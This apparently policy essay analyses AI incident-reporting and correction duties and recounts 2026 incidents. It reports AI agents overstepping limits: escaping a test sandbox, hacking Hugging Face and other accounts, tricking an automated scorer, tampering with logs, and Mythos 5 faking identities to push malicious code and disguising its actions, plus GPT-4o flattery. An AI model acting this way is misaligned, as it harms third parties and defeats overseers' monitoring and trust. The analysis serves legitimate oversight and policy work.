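| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Injury from weight theft or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer | Only deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |
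| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California, for models with a link to New York; some academic research is exempt | As in California, from a reasonable belief | As in California | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | As in California, from a reasonable belief | As in California | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infrastructure disruption; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No | No |
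| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The harms listed for Article 73; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | No, but one can require a signatory to update its risk report | Generally not, if the model never reaches the EU market |
| US federal law | Nobody solely because it develops AI models | No general trigger | No | No |

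### Correcting a false safety claim when nobody has been harmed

In the hypothetical described earlier, an engineer finds a month after release that a faulty scoring script produced the model's 99 percent refusal rate for hacking requests. The developer has no incident to report under any law in the table, because the model has harmed no one and deceived no one.

The three state laws use the same wording to prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. They also prohibit a large developer from making such a statement about whether it is following its own safety framework. A large developer that violates either rule can face a civil penalty even if no one has been harmed.

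This ban may not cover the 99 percent figure. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but not help with hacking. It includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The ban might still apply if the developer had presented the refusal rate as a defense against autonomous attacks. It would much more clearly cover a false refusal rate for biological weapons requests.

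Even then, the developer would have a strong defense. The ban does not apply to a statement made "in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances," even if it was wrong. The developer trusted its script, though a regulator could reply that a reasonable company would have read a sample of the answers before publishing the result.

Under accounting rules, good faith may protect a company from a fraud charge, but the company must still correct a material error. Tarrow Pumps, for example, did not know that its payroll software was wrong, and it still has to correct its accounts. The state AI laws also protect developers who make honest mistakes, but they do not require developers to correct those mistakes.

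The developer would take a greater risk by repeating the figure. If it put the 99 percent rate into a new document after the engineer's discovery, it could hardly claim good faith. It is less clear whether leaving the old system card online would count as repeating the statement. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the company to take the figure down, but the company could do that without announcing it.

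The developer's next publication might not correct the record either. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They can publish this information in a system card. The next card could give a correct refusal rate for the new model without mentioning the mistake in the previous card. Even a revision restatement would explain the error in a footnote.

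Corrections are optional even for incident reports. In all three states, a developer that learns more about a critical safety incident after its first report "may" file an amended one. The clearest penalty for leaving false information uncorrected applies to the registration statement that large developers must file in New York and Illinois. The office in charge can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the statement, as New York State Assembly's *A. 9449* sets out for New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so the daily penalty would not cover an honest error in test results.

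All three states require a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so a promise in the framework to correct false test results would be legally binding. But the developer doesn't have to make this promise, and could later remove it by publishing the change and a justification.

European law comes closer to requiring corrections. Signatories of the code of practice must give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, for example because the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, even if no harm has occurred. If the scoring error greatly understated the risk that the model would be misused in cyberattacks, the developer would probably have to update the report and record what had changed.

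This update requirement is the nearest equivalent to a restatement in current AI law, but the full update goes to the AI Office rather than the public. Signatories must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so customers might never learn that the refusal rate was wrong. A small error that did not affect the overall justification would not require an update.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will add a more direct duty when they take effect. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must take corrective action and, where applicable, inform the organizations using it. A materially false accuracy figure would plausibly trigger that duty even if no one was injured. The duty would cover the accuracy figure for a hiring tool or a credit-scoring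 system, but not a chatbot's refusal rate in a system card.

The Act's penalties for misleading information mainly cover what companies tell regulators, such as false answers to a request for documents. Unlike the state laws, the Act has no general ban on false public claims about safety, although EU consumer law separately prohibits misleading commercial claims.

American consumer law could also apply to the 99 percent figure. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive claim without proving that the company meant to deceive. This gives a developer a reason to stop using a figure it knows to be false. But the developer would generally not have to announce the mistake unless the commission brought a case and obtained an order requiring the announcement.

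A publicly traded developer, such as Anthropic since its listing in November 2026, may have a further duty to its investors. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court described a company's duty to correct a past statement within a reasonable time after learning that the statement was false when made. Courts disagree on how far this duty extends, and it would cover a misstated refusal rate only if the error was material to investors.

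These laws generally do not require a frontier developer to tell the public that a safety claim was wrong. New York may be able to add such a requirement without new legislation. The statute allows its regulator to consider further "reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, and its list of examples is not exhaustive. A rule requiring corrections would arguably fit within that power, though a developer could argue in court that it goes beyond what the legislature intended.

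## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and what was disclosed when

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public, so it largely decided for itself what to disclose and when. The account it gave in July was much shorter than the one available by late September.

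### Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's admission

The first public notice was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company had found an intruder in its systems earlier that week. It said that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It did not know which model the agent ran on, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the attack to law enforcement.

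OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a security alert on July 19 led the company to investigate its own agents. On July 20 the two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

In a public post on July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells, and to "an even more capable pre-release model." It said it had reduced the models' refusals to measure their hacking ability. OpenAI called its findings preliminary but did not say when it had first noticed anything unusual. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, described the post as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

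### What OpenAI added in July and August

By July 24, AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly urged OpenAI to release the details so others could study them, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported.

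Hugging Face published a long technical reconstruction on July 27, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post on July 28. One of them corrected the description of the model as "pre-release". The model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI put the correction above the original text and left the old description in place.

In another bullet point, OpenAI disclosed that during the same attack the models had used login credentials exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. They had also entered "a few" more accounts during other tests. OpenAI did not name the services but said it was notifying their owners. On July 29 it named the outside organizations helping with its review: the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

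Hugging Face also corrected its account. After July 27 it revised how long it said the attack had lasted and how it described the datasets, and on July 30 it corrected what it had said about third parties' involvement, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

On August 5, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. They also showed messages the agents had left for one another (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

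OpenAI's technical report followed on August 26 and described three earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and decided that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, another alert led them to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

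OpenAI conceded in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Its summary, published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead of "could have."

The report also disclosed that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had broken into OpenAI's systems as well, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Forlini noted that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and the messages its staff had shown at Black Hat.

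### The review by METR and Redwood Research

METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page report on the same day. Three researchers had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, according to a passage quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

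The review changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also tampered with the logs of their actions.

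OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and METR said this set "an excellent precedent." But the review covered only events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning in late May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the outlet that this left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it."

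### What outsiders found in September

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had taken over two user accounts by May 13 and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to a later Reuters story carried in Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). This looked like a search for weaknesses, but neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the July attack. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the May 13 event. That report said an agent had used an exposed credential that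 day to look for a file, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond this.

Reuters also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. One involved RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI employees learned that the company's agents were involved only when the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it. In that case, OpenAI failed to detect the incident, so it could not have disclosed it earlier.

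The time between an event and its disclosure varied widely.

| What happened | When | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents probed Hugging Face through user accounts | May 13 | Partly on August 26, more fully on September 17 | OpenAI, then an outside researcher through Reuters |
| Agents took over a German wiki | Spring | Early September | Reuters |
| An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI |
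| Staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue | June 27 | August 26 | OpenAI |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | July 11–13 | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | July 20 | July 21 | OpenAI |

### Why OpenAI had no clear duty to report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The only remaining category of reportable incident was a model deceiving its own developer.

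Arnold and Llerena (2026) had examined that category in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." They concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the incident, and that a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a brief summary.

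KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, and the statute's wording supports them.

The log tampering that METR and Redwood described would strengthen the case for deception. A lawyer could still dispute whether tricking an automated scorer subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring," and the state would also have to find an increase in catastrophic risk. But the evidence of tampering became public 16 days after Snow's statement, and only because OpenAI had let outside researchers see the transcripts.

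At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

European law is less settled. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but does not make clear what happens if a test model escapes and affects real systems. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty." *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

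OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, as Bastians and Herbosch noted. It also filed a serious incident report about the German wiki, although Hennis doubted the event met the Act's definition. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. The legal threshold is so uncertain that it is hard to tell whether the company applied one standard to all three.

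In October, the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarized a Euronews report.

### Other companies' disclosures and the push to change SB 53

In July, KQED cautioned that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean they had had no such incidents. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had broken into real systems during tests before release, Axios reported. Anthropic's model had gained access to three outside organizations. SB 53 did not require either company to report these incidents, and the public might not have known about them without the companies' announcements.

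On August 3, Delangue called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. The company defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

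That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. Because it includes conduct that "could" have this result, it might also cover the probing in May, which apparently led to no breach. The German wiki is a harder case, since a public wiki may hold nothing confidential.

OpenAI had opposed California's first AI safety bill in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Its request also came in the last days of the legislative session. Newsom responded in September with the executive order on wider incident reporting, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). State Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

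### Candor and outside pressure

OpenAI published more than any law clearly required, and much more than it needed to if its only aim was to protect its reputation. It accepted responsibility one day after discovering its agents' connection to the attack, and later disclosed internal warnings that outsiders would have struggled to find. It also gave critics of its safety practices a detailed record.

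OpenAI's role in the attack might well have come out even if the company had said nothing. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement, and on July 20 it told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. The earlier warnings were easier to keep private, but by the time OpenAI disclosed them, executives, legislators and several state attorneys general were asking questions.

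The account grew, but that does not prove that OpenAI withheld anything, since investigations take time and Hugging Face, the victim, also revised its findings. What OpenAI knew each time it published matters more. Some of its staff had seen all three warnings before the July 21 post. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 alert had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. The public record does not show when anyone at the company connected the warnings with Hugging Face. METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate OpenAI's response.

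On this evidence, OpenAI quickly admitted responsibility for the attack but was slow to disclose its earlier lapses. Readers would have had a better idea of what was missing if its July post had given the date of the first internal warning, much as a non-reliance notice gives the date of the company's conclusion, or had said that OpenAI was still looking for such a warning.

### Relevance to deployed models

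The incident began in a test, so it is weak evidence of how often a model in public use would do the same. The model that drove most of the attack was never meant for customers. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the test version ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production setup could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's summary does not give the underlying rates, and even a very low rate could matter for a product with many millions of users.

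The attack showed that a commercially available model can break into another company's systems once its developer removes the safeguards. Customers therefore depend heavily on the accuracy of claims about those safeguards. Nothing disclosed about the incident shows that any such claim in a published system card was false.

Outsiders would probably notice more failures in a deployed model, because they can see its answers and test it. They would still need the developer's help to explain many of those failures. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, but it could not tell which model was responsible when it published its notice on July 16.

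## Sorting AI failures by severity

California officials assessing the Hugging Face attack could only decide whether or not OpenAI had to report it. Accounting rules have a middle option, the revision restatement. A similar category for AI would let developers correct small errors without treating each one as an emergency. No regulator has adopted such categories for AI safety claims, so the scheme below is a proposal.

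### Two classes and a log

| Class | Accounting model | Which failures belong in it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major correction | Reissuance restatement | A reasonable user, deployer or regulator would have acted differently had they known | Publishes a separate correction notice |
| Minor correction | Revision restatement | The error is more than trivial, but would not have changed what any of them did | Corrects the claim in its next system card and marks the change |
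| Log entry | Immaterial error | The error is trivial | Records it internally |

A deployer is a company that builds the model into its own product. It might respond to news of a failure by adding a filter, delaying a launch or switching to another model. A user might only check the answers more carefully, but that should also count as acting differently. Otherwise the test would leave out everyone whose employer chose the model for them.

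Regulators need a stricter threshold, because they can send a letter asking about almost anything. For them, acting differently should mean a step such as delaying a release, ordering a fix or warning the public. Regulators also have to stand in for people who never use the model but are affected by it.

This top class is narrower than materiality in accounting. The Supreme Court has held that a fact can be material even if it would not have changed a shareholder's vote. A test based on action gives a developer and a regulator a particular decision to argue about, which is easier than arguing about whether something is "important." It also keeps down the number of notices, which readers would start to ignore if there were too many. However, some errors that people care about, but could have done nothing about, will be classed as minor corrections.

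A numerical threshold can help identify the least serious failures. A rule might let developers log any decline in a refusal rate of less than 0.5 percentage points without further analysis, unless something else about the failure made it serious. The developer would have to classify any failure with a larger decline, but the size of the decline alone would not determine the class.

### One decline, five measurements

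Suppose a system card reports that a model refuses 99.5 percent of dangerous requests. A faulty update cuts the rate to 98 percent, and engineers take six weeks to notice and fix the fault. People send the model 2 million dangerous requests a week.

The refusal rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but this led to 180,000 extra dangerous answers over six weeks. The model normally answers 0.5 percent of dangerous requests, or 10,000 a week. During the fault it answered 2 percent, or 40,000 a week.

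The table shows five ways to measure the same fault. The row on all requests assumes that the model handles a billion requests a week and that nothing else goes wrong.

| Measure | Without the fault | With the fault | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, during the six weeks | 99.5% | 98% | Down 1.5% |
| Dangerous requests answered, during the six weeks | 0.5% | 2% | Up 300% |
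| All requests handled safely, during the six weeks | 99.999% | 99.996% | Down 0.003% |
| Dangerous requests refused, over a full year | 99.5% | 99.33% | Down 0.17% |
| Dangerous requests answered, over a full year | 520,000 | 700,000 | Up 35% |

If a rule set the line between minor and major corrections at a 5 percent change, the developer's correction would be major by either measure based on dangerous answers, but at most minor by any measure based on refusals or on all requests. Every figure in the table is correct, so the classification depends on which denominator is used.

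The best choice depends on what readers use the claim for. A deployer relies on the safeguard to stop dangerous answers, so it cares about the ones that get through. So does anyone worried about a determined attacker, who can try again after a refusal. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs an average of 200 to get an answer at a 99.5 percent refusal rate, but 50 at 98 percent. The same drop in the refusal rate raises the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts from 22 to 64 percent.

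A disclosure rule should require developers to report both the relative increase in failures and the number of extra failures, because a large relative increase can mean very few extra failures. If a model's failure rate rose from one in a billion requests to four in a billion, it would have quadrupled, but a developer handling 2 million requests a week would expect only about one extra failure every three years.

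Even the number of answers is a poor guide to severity until someone has read them. Many of the 180,000 answers could be useless, or could have gone to a few people who each sent thousands of requests. The developer could have experts grade a random sample of several hundred. The fault might still be a minor correction if the requests were for insults. But if they were for help with nerve agents, a few complete answers could justify the top class, however small their share of the total, and a sample of several hundred could easily miss them.

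Assuming the sample contained a fair number of usable answers, this fault should count as a major correction. A company that had built the model into a chemistry tutor for teenagers would probably have added its own filter or taken the tutor offline had it known. The fault should still count as major after the repair, because the company could search its records from those six weeks for students who had received such answers.

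The rule also has to name the measures in advance, because a developer that could choose them afterwards would nearly always find one that made the fault look small.

### Small declines that add up

Now suppose the model has no sudden fault, but each of four updates lowers its refusal rate by 0.4 points, which is below the 0.5-point threshold.

| Version | Refusal rate | Decline since the previous version | Decline since the published claim | Dangerous answers a week |
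|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 99.5% | None | None | 10,000 |
| Update 1 | 99.1% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 18,000 |
| Update 2 | 98.7% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 26,000 |
| Update 3 | 98.3% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points | 34,000 |
| Update 4 | 97.9% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points | 42,000 |

A developer that compares each version only with the one before would make four log entries and never correct the claim, even though the model ends up slightly worse than it was during the six-week fault. Tarrow Pumps' payroll error built up in the same way. A developer that measured both the decline since the last version and the total decline, as Bulletin 108 requires for accounting errors, would find that the model crossed the threshold at the second update, when the total decline reached 0.8 points.

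Random variation in testing makes the cumulative measurement even more useful. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the developer would expect 5 failures at launch and 9 after the first update, a difference that chance could easily produce. It would need about 7,000 prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a decline that small. After the fourth update, it would expect 21 failures in 1,000 prompts, an increase since launch that chance would be unlikely to produce.

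Comparing a model with its previous version reveals a different problem. Suppose a system card reports a refusal rate of 99 percent, unannounced improvements raise it to 99.8 percent, and a later update lowers it to 99.1 percent. The published claim is still true, but dangerous answers have risen from 4,000 to 18,000 a week. A deployer that ran its own tests when the rate was 99.8 percent would want to know. But because nothing the developer published is false, a line in the next system card would probably be enough.

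A new system card should not automatically restart the cumulative count. If the developer prints 98.7 percent next to the old 99.5 percent, readers can see the decline and compare later versions with the new figure. If the card gives only the new figure, someone who relied on the old one may never notice the difference.

### Factors that could raise the class

Numbers alone will miss some serious failures, just as a 5 percent rule did in accounting before Bulletin 99. An AI rule could have its own list of circumstances that make a numerically small failure serious. These four are proposals, and none comes from an existing law:

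- A safeguard named in a safety claim failed. If a system card lists a filter for biological weapons requests and the filter was switched off for a day, readers were relying on something that was not there.
- A release decision depended on the claim. An error of half a point matters more if the correct figure would have put the model above the developer's own limit for release.
- The model deceived its operators, meaning the people running or supervising it.
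- The error hid a decline from the developer's previous model, so that customers who upgraded got a weaker safeguard without knowing it.

The first proposal should apply only when a safeguard stops working for a whole category of requests, or when a trick for getting around it works reliably and is easy to copy. People constantly find ways around safeguards, so counting every successful trick as a failed safeguard would fill the most severe class within days.

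Deception belongs on the list because it damages the evidence for other claims. If a model misled the people testing it, all the results from that test are in doubt. Proving that a model intended to deceive may be impossible, so the factor should depend on whether what the model wrote or did led its operators to believe something false.

These factors should only raise a failure's severity level, so that developers cannot use them to excuse a large error, as some companies tried to do with Bulletin 99's list.

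### Published severity scales

Published scales for AI failures mostly rank harm. The best known comes from the OECD. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 pieces of information for an incident report. Seven are mandatory, including severity, which can be hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or "other." An incident is an event that harms people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment and that an AI system caused, directly or indirectly. A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. The definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which reserves "disaster" for events that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope.

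The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news reports, but its severity field is cruder. Perset and colleagues described the field as mostly about physical harm, with entries for hazard, injury and death. It would be hard to use it to rate a failure such as a chatbot giving a million people the wrong election date.

Wei and Heim ranked events by how close they came to causing harm. Their four levels, from lowest to highest, are a hazard, exposure to the hazard (a "situation"), a near miss and a harm event. The levels do not measure how large the harm was or could have been, so a trivial harm event ranks above a near miss that was almost a catastrophe.

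| Scale | Levels | What raises the level | Where the six-week fault would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Hazard to disaster | Actual or plausible harm | Hazard or serious hazard, unless someone links an answer to harm |
| OECD monitor | Hazard, injury, death | Mostly physical harm | Hazard |
| Wei and Heim | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Closeness to harm | Situation, or higher if someone used an answer |
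| California's SB 53 | Reportable or not | Mostly injury or very large losses | Not reportable on these facts |
| Proposed classes | Log entry, minor correction, major correction | Whether people would have acted differently | Major correction |

A developer can rarely use a harm scale promptly, because it can count the 180,000 dangerous answers in its own records but usually cannot see what people did with them. It can assess much sooner whether its customers would have wanted a warning. But the proposed classes are a poor guide to how much damage a failure has done, so an emergency service would need the harm scale.

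Adding another scale could make AI incident reporting less consistent. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that the two main public databases of AI incidents defined harm in conflicting ways, which made their entries hard to compare. One of them counts damage to the company's own reputation and finances as harm. Dixon and Frase wanted a single standard classification with room for the needs of particular fields.

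A correction rule could add to the OECD form instead of creating a competing one. The form has no field for a published claim that the failure contradicted, and the AI system's name and version are optional. The OECD expects other reporting systems to make more fields mandatory, so a regulator could require the contradicted claim as well as the system's name and version.

The classes are easier to judge when applied to real failures, which have missing baselines and disputed test conditions. In the cases below, the class reflects only how serious the failure was. The developer's duty to issue a correction notice would also depend on whether it had published a claim that turned out to be false.

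### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and explained the decision publicly the next day. In a longer account on May 2, it said that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but that it had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

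The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable was a major failure under the proposed test. Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine would have given its encouragement less weight had they known about the problem. The fault lasted only a few days, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

The numerical measures don't help here because OpenAI had not been measuring sycophancy and had no earlier rate for comparison. Someone has to judge from examples how much more sycophantic the model became, and the examples that spread online were probably among the worst.

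OpenAI probably had not made a false claim, either. Its published guidelines for model behavior said that models should not be sycophantic, but this was a goal, much like a commitment in a safety framework. A rule limited to correcting false claims would not have required a notice. A broader rule could treat a published description of intended behavior as a claim about the product, but developers might then stop publishing such descriptions. In any case, OpenAI voluntarily did most of what a notice would have required.

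### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could hack by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way in through a real open-source project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code, created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the agents' actions had a limited effect.

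On the OECD's scale, this would probably be a hazard or a serious hazard, because a serious incident requires serious harm. AISI (2026) nevertheless called it "a serious incident" while stating that it had caused no harm. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the model's behavior severe.

The denominator matters here too. AISI reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gave the figure for Mythos 5 alone, 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. AISI's report contains the numbers for both calculations. Anyone deciding whether to use Mythos 5 needs the higher figure, while the lower one is more useful for judging AISI's testing program.

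It is much harder to judge whether either figure applies outside the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking. It had not told the agent to leave real people alone, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. AISI said these conditions did not reflect how the public gets access to frontier models, but Mythos 5 is not available to the public. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers it by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety filters built into its public model, Fable 5. For those customers, the test was closer to normal use than AISI's caveat suggests.

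Follow-up experiments make the faulty instructions less convincing as an excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the scene in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers paused the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

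Mythos 5 frequently attacked after stating that doing so would cause harm. A security team with access to the model would very likely have restricted its internet access or watched it more closely if the team had known this, so the failure belongs in the major class. The result also casts doubt on any safety claim that rests on asking a model what it would do. Five of the six other models the researchers tested this way also frequently attacked after stating that doing so would cause harm.

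Reasonable people could disagree about whether Mythos 5 deceived its operators. Its fake identities were aimed at the maintainer, not at AISI, but it often justified the attack by reasoning, on bad evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. In one case it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warned that reasoning like this can mislead the software that monitors a model. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because its reasoning made its actions look acceptable. If the factor depends on effect and not intent, misleading a monitor this way would be close to deceiving an operator.

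Sorting failures also requires deciding whose failure each one was. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together several different failures that summer. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. He said all of them lacked monitoring. AISI's missing monitor was a fault in the test that Anthropic could not be expected to correct, but Mythos 5's readiness to attack a stranger was a fact about Anthropic's product. Anthropic would need to issue a correction notice only if that behavior contradicted something it had published, such as a claim that Mythos 5 stays within the limits of its task.

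### Wrong answers about voting

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a study of what seven AI services told voters. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) puts the total at 151,872 answers about voting and candidates. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarized an NPR report. Errors in 5.9 percent of answers could have led a voter to, for example, miss a deadline or go to the polls on the wrong day.

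The gap between those two figures shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate study, classed 29 percent of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. It classed 12 percent as capable of seriously misleading someone. The lower figure in each study is the relevant one for the proposed test, since an answer that omits a minor detail would rarely change what a voter does.

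An average across seven services is also a poor guide to any one developer's performance. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Gardner also reported large gaps between answers in English and in Spanish. A developer should therefore check whether a failure that looks minor on average is major for one group of users.

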